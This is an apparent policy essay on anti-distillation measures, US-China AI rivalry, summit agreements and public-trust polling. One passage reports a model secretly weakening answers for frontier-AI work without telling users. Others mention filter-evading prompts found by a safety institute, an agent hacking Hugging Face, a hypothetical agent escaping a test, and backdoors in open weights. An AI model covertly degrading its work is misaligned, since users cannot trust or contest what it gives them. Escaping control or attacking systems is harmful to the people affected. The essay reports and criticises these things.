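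So the API now rejects a conversation if anyone has changed the messages, tools or standing instructions that preceded a thinking block. On several models this applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, but on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to everyone. The rule also restricts honest developers, many of whom shorten long conversations or change the available tools midway. They can still do so if they discard the encrypted reasoning, but without it Claude may produce far more tokens.

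Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same announcement, describes a test of how much the hidden traces help in training another model. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. When trained on summaries of the reasoning instead, it scored 71.8%, with about 44% more failures. Without the student's score before training, it is impossible to say how much it learned from the summaries.

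Anthropic also uses filters to stop customers extracting its models' reasoning, and says their false-positive rate is below 0.1%. At that rate, the filters could block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests, and safety researchers may well make a disproportionate share of those blocked. The filters stop requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or to write it inside particular tags. A researcher checking whether a model's stated reasoning matches its behaviour might make similar requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests.

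These measures are a response to distillation, but not necessarily to the claim that it threatens national security. A company that saw distillation only as a breach of contract would have the same reason to hide its reasoning traces, as OpenAI did in 2024. Anthropic does cite safety first, saying that distillers have released capable models without adequate safeguards. It also says it turned away substantial revenue from distillers, though keeping rivals from copying Claude is presumably worth more to it than that revenue.

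### Checks on researchers

In its February disclosure, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because distillers most often used these routes to set up false accounts. It did not say how many genuine applicants the new checks had delayed or refused. The checks probably burden independent researchers and small laboratories most, because they cannot point to a well-known employer. Researchers at majority Chinese-owned companies had already lost access under the 2025 ban.

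In June, Anthropic tried a less visible restriction. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model's safeguards. When Fable 5 detected work on frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them, Anthropic would make the model's answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. The case against Chinese distillers rests on the same worry, but this policy also applied to American developers.

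Safety researchers could not tell whether the restriction applied to them, since much of their work involves training models. The essay's author asked friends in the field, and almost none could rule it out, so they hesitated to use Fable at all. Anthropic may have had a technical reason for secrecy. Programs that search for jailbreaks learn by trying many prompts and seeing which ones a model blocks, and they learn much less if a weakened answer looks like an ordinary one. But secrecy would also have made it harder for Anthropic to correct its filters, because honest users cannot report mistakes they cannot see.

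*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised the day after the release and made the limits visible. The company warned that its filters might flag more harmless requests while it refined them. One commenter on the essay said that Fable had handed the task to a weaker model while they were checking the mathematics in a published paper. Goldman also quotes an objection that making the limits visible did not address. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

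In September, three American security agencies recommended that providers secretly alter their answers to users they suspect of distilling their models. Anthropic had already abandoned this tactic with another group of users.

### Should Americans use Chinese models?

Researchers who cannot get what they need from closed models can turn to open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Alibaba's Qwen was the base for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. In *Open models recap*, a podcast from July, Lambert and Brand say that researchers now design much of their work on language models around the small Qwen models, and that switching to American alternatives such as Google's Gemma could take several generations of models.

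The release of Kimi K3 that month started an argument over whether Americans should use such models. Fedasiuk reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. The investor Bill Gurley argued in the *Washington Post* that requiring licenses for open models on the grounds that they are dangerous would go against the free-market principles behind American innovation. A group representing small technology companies urged President Trump not to ban them. All three have money at stake. Small companies save on fees, and Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models.

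The opposing camp wants to restrict Chinese models or ban them from American infrastructure, and the alleged theft is only one of its reasons. A stronger reason is that nobody can confirm from a model's weights that it has no backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Sequoia Capital notes that such behaviour can survive later training. It does not accuse any Chinese developer of planting a backdoor, and it thinks the risk may be acceptable in many consumer products but not in defence or critical infrastructure. This concern applies whether or not a model was distilled from an American one.

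An incident at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, supports the case against banning Chinese models. As Lambert and Brand recount it, an AI agent tried to hack the company's systems in July. Hugging Face tried to use GPT and Claude to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a less capable model from Z.ai, a Chinese company. A ban would have left an American defender without that option, while attackers abroad could have kept using Chinese models. One incident does not show how often this happens, and American companies could also solve the problem by giving verified defenders better access to their models.

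The US government has so far restricted only its own use of Chinese models, not private use. In July, officials were considering procurement limits, cybersecurity warnings and regulatory pressure as alternatives to an outright ban, according to an Axios report summarised in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). In October, the government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products.

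Congress may extend the restrictions to models and software that Americans have built on Chinese ones. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two proposals:

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it would restrict besides the Chinese models themselves |
|---|---|---|
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Federal agencies, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research | Software that relies on them |
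| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Defense Department | "Derivative models", including those substantially derived from them by fine-tuning or distillation |

Section 1651 could affect American models too. The Pentagon might have to decide whether Nvidia's Nemotron models are "substantially" Chinese, given how much they learned from Chinese ones. A developer who hoped to sell to the military would have reason to avoid Chinese models from the start, even in research unrelated to defence.

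Lambert fears that legal uncertainty will drive Americans away from Chinese models. He writes on Interconnects that an American replacement would take at least six months to become widely used. By then many researchers would have moved to closed systems or to other subjects. His estimate may be a little pessimistic, because American companies have since released more open models, including Reflection AI's Beam in October.

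Restrictions on closed models may also protect open ones. Zhou reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, suggested that companies' own defences against distillation could reduce the need for the government to intervene in open models. Researchers might then get less from Claude's API but keep access to open models such as Kimi and Qwen.

### Learning from Kimi but not from Claude

Moonshot released Kimi for others to build on, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. An American developer may therefore train a competing model on Kimi's answers but not on Claude's. According to Sequoia Capital, the American AI company Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently, then used text generated by Kimi K2.5 to begin supervised fine-tuning.

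If Moonshot distilled Claude, as Anthropic alleges, some of Claude's abilities may have reached American developers through China. These developers could lawfully learn from Moonshot's model, while Anthropic's terms barred them from learning from Claude directly. Nobody knows how much they gained this way, because nobody knows how much Moonshot gained. The legal difference is also not clear-cut, because American courts might not enforce such terms. But a small company is unlikely to risk losing its account or being sued to test them.

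AI companies' terms of use can restrict people well beyond their commercial rivals. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's consumer terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing products and list training any AI model as an example. Read literally, that could cover a graduate student's experiment. Academics have relied on companies not enforcing such terms, which becomes riskier as the companies build better tools for detecting distillation.

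This asymmetry comes from each company's choices about what to sell and what to give away, not from the security claim. But the measures that claim inspired would leave the asymmetry in place. H.R. 8283, the House bill against "model extraction attacks", would punish foreigners for breaking the terms without giving Americans any right to train on the outputs.

Sequoia, a venture capital firm, proposes that American companies sell training rights to verified firms in the United States and allied countries. The rights could cover older models or particular abilities and exclude the most sensitive ones in biology and cybersecurity. Start-ups of the kind Sequoia invests in would be the likely buyers, but the idea would also suit a university that wanted written permission. But Sequoia would let buyers publish the resulting models, so a Chinese developer could download abilities that American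 companies had tried to keep from it, though later and in weaker form.

### Are Chinese companies becoming less open?

Western researchers' access to Chinese models depends on decisions made in China, and some companies there are sharing less. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not release the weights. MiniMax still publishes weights but has made its licences increasingly restrictive, according to Lambert and Brand.

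The trend is not uniform. In July Alibaba promised to release the weights of its next big model, apparently Qwen 3.8. Lambert and Brand called this a big change, so Qwen4-Max looks more like a return to Alibaba's earlier practice than a new policy. Tencent, by contrast, has loosened its licence terms. It used to bar anyone in the European Union, Britain or South Korea from using its open models, but it released a recent one under a standard licence without those limits.

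Alibaba has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed. Its small open models attract developers who may become cloud customers, while a model that can compete with Claude is worth charging for. As a listed company, MiniMax has shareholders to satisfy.

Beijing could also be pressing companies to hold back, since officials have discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, examines a July speech by Xi Jinping that many people took as a firm commitment to open source. Xi followed his call for openness with the need to "ensure security and controllability", and Webster concludes that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. Its draft export rules from October would give open-source releases automatic licences, which suggests that it favoured openness at that point.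 A commercial explanation for Qwen4-Max is therefore more likely than a government order, and no public evidence connects it with the American accusations.

If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, Western researchers would keep the versions they had already downloaded. Sequoia Capital points out that products built on those versions would still work but gradually fall behind. Research on them would fall behind too, since a finding about an old model may not hold for newer ones.

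### Conferences and co-authors

On 23 March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, announced in a handbook that they would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government database that covered far more organisations than the conference had to exclude, as The Transmitter explains. The Wire China (2026) reports that the rule would have shut out Chinese companies such as Huawei and SenseTime. Four days later the organisers reversed the rule, apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers.

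The dispute continued after the reversal. The China Association for Science and Technology accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). Even after the apology, the association refused to count papers accepted at the 2026 conference when assessing scientists' work. Chinese professional bodies withdrew travel funding, and Caixin Global (2026) reports that senior researchers resigned from their roles in the conference. A Chinese scientist who had helped run peer review in earlier years told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" at home. Chinese researchers had presented more papers than Americans at the previous year's conference, so both sides would lose a great deal from a lasting boycott.

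There is no sign that distillation had anything to do with the handbook, though it appeared a month after OpenAI and Anthropic made their accusations. The organisers were trying to follow sanctions law, and Huawei and SenseTime had been under American restrictions for years. The episode is better evidence of the effect of long-standing sanctions on science, since one wrong link was enough to start a boycott.

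Collaboration between American and Chinese scientists was falling long before the dispute. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that joint work on AI peaked in 2019. American scientists blame visa restrictions and the China Initiative, a programme from Trump's first term that was meant to fight economic espionage but ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, says people now worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university finds it very hard to attract applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

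Some of the decline may have a more benign cause. Authors based in China wrote 40% of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published last year, double the share in 2020. Chinese researchers may now need foreign partners less, and joint papers make up a smaller share when Chinese output grows this quickly. Growth in Chinese research would not explain why an American professor avoids Chinese colleagues, but fear of official scrutiny would. That fear, however, comes from a broader suspicion of China that predates the distillation claim.

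### When closure makes AI safer

The best argument for keeping a powerful model closed is that its developer can correct mistakes. A company that finds its API too permissive can restrict it the same day, and can later loosen restrictions that prove too strict. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer who publishes weights loses control of them. The developer cannot take them back if someone later finds a dangerous use.

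Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models shows how a temporary restriction can help. The company first gave access to a few organisations so they could find and fix software weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. The benefit lasts only until someone else releases a comparable model. Given the recent gap between American and Chinese models, that might take six to eight months, or less if distillation succeeds. Hiding reasoning traces may therefore give defenders more time, even if the company's main purpose is to protect its business.

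This argument is strongest for dangerous skills such as finding flaws in software, and much weaker for ordinary research on how models learn. It also does not justify keeping safety evaluators out. Britain's AI Security Institute recently published a way of finding prompts that defeat Anthropic's filters across many requests, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. The method depends on seeing which prompts the filters flag. Criminals could exploit the same information, but if Anthropic had hidden it from everyone, the institute would have had much more trouble finding the weakness.

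Companies could give vetted evaluators the full reasoning traces under contract, much as Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos. This would protect the traces from distillers without making outsiders rely on the company's account of how its model behaves. But the company would decide whom to admit, and it might prefer evaluators who had not embarrassed it before. An independent body could choose the evaluators instead, though a government agency might favour researchers from its own country.

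## What has it done to international cooperation on AI safety?

Suspicion has made some American and Chinese researchers keep their distance from each other, and it could do the same to their governments. In a dissertation on macrosecuritization, finished shortly before his death in 2023, Nathan Sears argued that great powers fail to act on threats to humanity when they treat those threats as matters of national security. The US government spent much of 2026 describing AI as a contest with China, so if Sears was right, cooperation on the dangers of AI should have suffered.

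### Why Sears expected failure

Sears thought that the great powers together decide whether the world treats something as a threat to everyone (macrosecuritization). According to the dissertation abstract reprinted in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, they are torn between seeing security as protecting humanity from a shared danger and seeing it as protecting their own nation against a rival. If the national view prevails, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat", and macrosecuritization fails.

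Sears named three conditions that help determine which account prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the influence and interests of the people raising the alarm at home, and the beliefs of political leaders. In 2026 all three favoured the national account in Washington. Chinese models were only months behind American ones. The AI companies had commercial reasons to warn about China. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

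Sears studied three cases: the attempt to control atomic energy internationally from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014. The atomic case fits his theory well. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international control system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first. Neither would accept being the weaker party in the meantime, and an arms race followed.

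The biological weapons case is more awkward, because the two rivals agreed on a ban in the middle of the Cold War. Agreement was easier because American officials saw little military use for such weapons and the convention did not require inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. Whether the case counts as a success depends on whether one judges it by the signing of the treaty or by compliance with it.

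Scholars disagree about other cases too. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded, whereas others count the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons as a partial success. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find the existing explanations of failure piecemeal and look instead to ideas about time, because anyone who warns of extinction is asking people to believe that humanity's time could run out.

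In 2020, Sears proposed that governments build security policy around human survival, and Hobson and Corry responded by asking whose power this would serve. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) applies Sears's idea to nuclear weapons but notes that national security and human survival are often intertwined. A war that ended civilisation would also end the nations that fought it. A government could therefore help protect humanity purely out of national self-interest.

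### The argument over *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He expected the government to take charge of building it, as it had with the atomic bomb. Safety was part of his argument. He thought the United States could spend six extra months on safety research at the critical moment if it led by one or two years, but not if it led by only one or two months.

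Gideon Futerman, who writes about existential risk, applied Sears's thesis to the essay that summer. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", three described the race with China and only one clearly referred to the danger from AI itself. In Futerman's view, Aschenbrenner was helping to start the race he claimed to forecast, because officials who believe a race is inevitable will join it.

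The word counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasised but don't refute his argument. Futerman raises a more substantial objection, that a government that wins a lead by treating AI as a matter of survival may be unable to slow down afterwards. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's effort to build a bomb had failed, and American politicians later feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Futerman adds that other nuclear powers might attack before superintelligence was ready if they believed it would let the United States disarm them.

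The American lead averages about seven months, which is less than the margin Aschenbrenner wanted, but US officials now talk about China the way he did. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

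Futerman wanted governments to consider a moratorium on the most advanced AI, or a single international project to build it. He also pointed out that much existing work on AI safety, such as testing, technical standards and international reports, belongs to ordinary politics and doesn't need an emergency to justify it. He worried that a national race would crowd out this work.

### Would a different story change anything?

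One reply to Sears and Futerman is that incentives block agreement, however leaders describe them. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

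A simple model shows where incentives and stories each come in. Suppose that two governments promise to hold back a dangerous kind of AI. If both keep the promise, each gains *B* from the lower risk of disaster. If only one keeps it, that government falls behind and loses *L*. If it breaks the promise, it gains and loses nothing. A government that thinks the other will keep its word with probability *q* should keep its own only if

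$$qB > (1-q)L, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{L}{B+L}$$

If the harm from falling behind would equal the benefit of a safer world, the government needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back. If its leaders think the harm would be nine times the benefit, they need to be more than 90% confident. The formula leaves out whatever a government gains by racing while its rival holds back. If that gain is larger than the benefit of a safer world (*B*), no amount of trust is enough.

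People who stress incentives assume that the technology determines these quantities. A more capable AI would strengthen an army, and neither government can see what the other is training. In Sears's account, leaders learn how large *B* and *L* are partly from advisers and lobbyists, so a securitizing move can raise *L* without any change in the technology. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Inspections would raise *q* even if both sides kept talking about a race, while describing the competition differently might do little if cheating remained easy.

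Sears's cases can't settle whether distrust or the gap in capability matters more, because in 1946 the Soviet Union both distrusted the United States and lacked the bomb that the United States had. Sears also counts a macrosecuritization as a failure if states do too little to reduce the danger, so researchers have to judge the response separately from the narrative about the threat, or the theory becomes circular.

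### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. US officials raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July. Despite this dispute, the two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI again in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

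Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold the next session of their AI dialogue in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes China's one-page statement as light on details.

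*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts that each government published. The two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" according to the American text and an "AI Dialogue" according to the Chinese one. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless as long as officials on both sides have the same technology in mind.

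More importantly, neither text defines an incident. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a prompt call from Washington could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. The call would also reveal what the model can do and how the company lost control of it, so Washington might hesitate to make it. American officials might also want to use the channel to complain about distillation, which Beijing considers a normal commercial matter.

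Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, for an hour, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo Finance is a weak source for this. It also reports an agreement to maintain the trade truce, whereas a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne suggests that the leaders left the truce for their next meeting, in Miami in December.

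The understanding on military AI has a better source, since Bessent described it on television the day after the meeting, but his wording varied. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone's choice of target, while a general could satisfy the last by giving a single order at the start of a campaign. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

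| Meeting | What the two sides agreed about AI | Form | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To hold a dialogue | Agreement at a summit | What the dialogue should produce |
| Washington, September | A further session in November, and a channel for incidents | Separate statements by each government | What counts as an incident, and what each side must disclose |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails" | Press report | What the guardrails are |
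| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's account on television | "Involved", "major", and how either side could check |

The military understanding requires little change from the United States. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had already said it had no interest in fully autonomous weapons, and in 2024 President Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is accurate, Trump and Xi extended that principle to conventional war, which would be real progress if their armed forces turned it into rules.

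It also leaves out Russia. In a separate paper, Sears compared eight leading states and found that three of them (China, Russia and the United States) could threaten humanity's survival. Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for talks in Shenzhen on the same day. The three leaders issued a joint declaration, but according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026), they reached no new agreement on advanced technology.

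### Do they mean the same thing by safety?

Even a detailed text might not settle what the two governments had promised, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A Chinese official who promises to cooperate on *anquan* may mean accidents, attacks by hackers, or content that threatens social order. English speakers can use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks, although Britain and the United States have both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

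Guo and Zhang believe that differences of this kind stand in the way of international coordination. The policy texts they compared include the European Union's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI, and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They then scored each pair of terms with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

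$$\text{NPMI}(x,y) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

*P*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain term *x*, and *P*(*x*,*y*) is the share that contain both terms. The score is 1 if the terms only appear together and 0 if they appear together no more often than they would by chance. Guo and Zhang linked two terms if their score was high enough, and counted each term's links to the other 49 in its network.

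| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | "High risk" (18) | "Risk" (19) | *Anquan* (14) |
| Links for "safety" or *anquan* | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Its closest associate, with the score | "Health" (0.52) | "Robustness" (0.38) | "Stability" (0.24) |
| How often that associate appears | 83 times | Apparently once | At least 9 times |

Guo and Zhang infer from the closest associations with AI safety that European officials see it as a form of product safety, Americans as an engineering problem, and Chinese officials as part of social stability. They conclude that the three are regulating different things under the same name, so technical adjustments cannot bring their rules into line.

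The European result is based on plenty of text, but the American one is based on a single use of the word "robustness". The word appears in exactly 15 windows, the number of successive windows that one use falls within. Its score is high because that use happens to be close to the word "safety". One sentence in an executive order cannot show how the American government thinks.

Guo and Zhang's figures give little support to their further claim that *anquan* is a "super-node" that uniquely connects technical terms with political goals. *Anquan* has 14 links, the same number as "safety" has in the European and American texts. It scores only 0.05 on betweenness, which measures how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others, against 0.30 for "research and development" and 0.29 for "algorithm". Comparing link counts also favors *anquan*, because it means both "safety" and "security".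 "Security" has another 12 links in both sets of English-language texts, so a single English word for both ideas might well have had more links than *anquan*.

The association with stability is more believable, because it fits other research on Chinese policy. But Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts describe an ideal, which officials may not follow in practice. The only American document they name is Biden's order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, so it is a poor guide to the people who negotiated in 2026. Those negotiators agreed to set up a channel without agreeing on a name for the technology. They avoided the problem of *anquan* by writing about "incidents", but the problem could return when someone has to decide whether a particular event counts as an incident.

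### Despite the rivalry, because of it, or only in words?

Washington took hostile steps shortly before both autumn summits. Three security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation 15 days before Xi arrived in Washington. The Commerce Department announced its rule on overseas data centres on 16 November, and the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump has also rejected global rules for AI. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, according to ABC News.

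The meetings and agreements went ahead anyway, so there is a good case that cooperation grew despite securitization. Both governments kept safety separate from competition, and Bessent said that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". Diplomacy also restrained securitization at times, reportedly including in DeepSeek's case. It did not restrain the chip rule, so a summit gave Chinese companies only partial protection.

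Cooperation may also have grown because of a different kind of securitization. In the weeks before Xi's visit, an Anthropic researcher resigned over what he considered reckless risks, and another put the chance that AI would "kill all humans" within a decade at 10%. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the United Nations Security Council during the week of the summit. In warnings like these, humanity is the referent object, meaning what must be protected, and they gave Trump and Xi a reason to be seen acting. But they don't explain the whole process, because the two leaders had already agreed to the dialogue in May.

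Sears treated the national and human accounts as competing, but some people who gave these warnings used both. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead and create "significant national security risk". A listener could take this as a reason to negotiate with China or to try to stay ahead of it.

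Fear of a rival can produce cooperation. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, because each feared that the other might start a war by mistake. The AI incident channel has the same purpose. In Corry's terms, it deals with a risk that could harm either side, and it requires neither to stop seeing the other as a threat. The distillation claim contributed little to this cooperation. Nothing the two governments have announced deals with distillation, and a channel for accidents would have been just as useful if no Chinese company had ever copied Claude.

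Some of the progress is only verbal so far. The governments have announced no inspections and no limits on what either may train or deploy. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News. That is a reasonable hope, since officials who already know one another will manage a crisis better. But the contacts must be regular to have that effect, and a change of mood in either government could end them.

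The distillation dispute may harm technical cooperation more than it harms summits. To help a Chinese developer make its models safer, an American company might have to explain how it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, or share the reasoning traces it now hides even from its own customers. There is no public evidence that either government has proposed such an exchange, so it is impossible to tell whether the dispute prevented one or the two sides would have avoided it anyway.

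The events of 2026 contradict Sears's prediction if it meant that rivals would not cooperate at all. They support it if it meant that rivals would not give up national power to protect humanity, because the agreements do not require either side to give up any computing power or models. The incentive explanation predicts the same result. The two explanations would predict different results if the governments found a reliable way to inspect each other's data centres. If they then accepted limits while still calling each other a threat, incentives would have been the main obstacle, whereas a refusal would make Sears's explanation look stronger.

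## What has it done to public trust?

Companies and officials have not yet needed the public's agreement to treat distillation as a security threat, but they may need it later if they want people to believe new warnings or accept the burdens of acting on them. Pollsters do not appear to have asked Americans whether they believe distillation is a security threat, and no known study measures how the claim has affected public trust. Existing surveys provide a baseline level of trust and some idea of how people respond to similar claims.

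People can also trust AI companies, the government and the security claim to different degrees. Someone may be sure that Moonshot copied Claude and still not trust Anthropic to build AI safely.

### Companies and the government

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. Anthropic published its accusation on the last day, so the results are a baseline for measuring any later reaction. The table gives the share of people with little or no confidence, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

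| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |

Overall distrust of the companies stayed the same only because supporters of different parties moved in opposite directions. The change of president probably explains most of the shift in views of the government. If people judge the government's handling of AI largely by who is in office, a dispute over distillation would have to be very prominent to show up in these figures.

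Other polls also found little trust in the government. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, commissioned *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), which asked 1,800 registered voters in December 2025 how much they trusted the Trump administration "to regulate AI in a way that protects the public". Only 36% answered a great deal or a fair amount, and 55% answered not a lot or not at all. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans say the government has done too little to regulate AI, and 8% say it has done too much.

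Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,152 adults, found that trust in AI remained low and largely unchanged. A separate survey by Gallup and Bentley University found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had become less favourable after improving for two years, and that young adults had grown more sceptical of how businesses use it.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 people each, one from February and March and the other from June and July. The White House accused Chinese developers of distillation between the two. Even if both surveys asked the same questions, comparing the answers would not isolate the effect of the accusations, because Trump also went to Beijing in that period.

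One poll did ask about a particular security claim, though the claim was made against an American company. On 25 February, the day after Pete Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, surveyed 1,976 adults. It found that 47% considered penalising Anthropic government overreach, while 29% thought it necessary for national security. Respondents also opposed using emergency laws to make AI companies comply, by 45% to 35%. The appeal to national security did not persuade most respondents, though many can hardly have followed a dispute that had just become public.

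### Do Americans believe in the threat from China?

Most Americans accept the general idea behind the distillation claim. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that studies technological competition. In it, 87% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades. *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (OPB, 2026) describes a May poll in which almost eight in ten respondents said China wants to be the dominant world leader. But respondents largely saw China as an economic rival and wanted to keep a strong trading relationship with it.

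The closest result to the distillation claim comes from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI safety. Its *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reports a survey of 1,023 likely voters on 18 June 2026. Two-thirds said that keeping powerful AI away from America's adversaries should rank above faster innovation, which 21% preferred. The survey also found that 64% wanted to restrict sales of advanced chips "when national security requires it". That wording is hard to disagree with because its premise is the security need that opponents of the restrictions would dispute.

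The distillation claim also depends on the United States having a lead worth copying, and few Americans think it has one. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 36% said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. Government tests put Chinese models several months behind American ones. People who think China is ahead may doubt that it needs to copy American models, or they may welcome copying as an explanation for its lead, but nobody has asked them which.

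### Safety rules or a lead over China?

American politicians often argue that strict rules would let China win, and several pollsters have asked the public about this trade-off. Gallup and SCSP asked US adults one version of the question in 2025, with results reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. A Fox News poll, described in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), mentioned China in its question. The polling firm Change Research asked voters whether they would risk the American lead, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

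| Poll | Sample | Safety option | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for safety |
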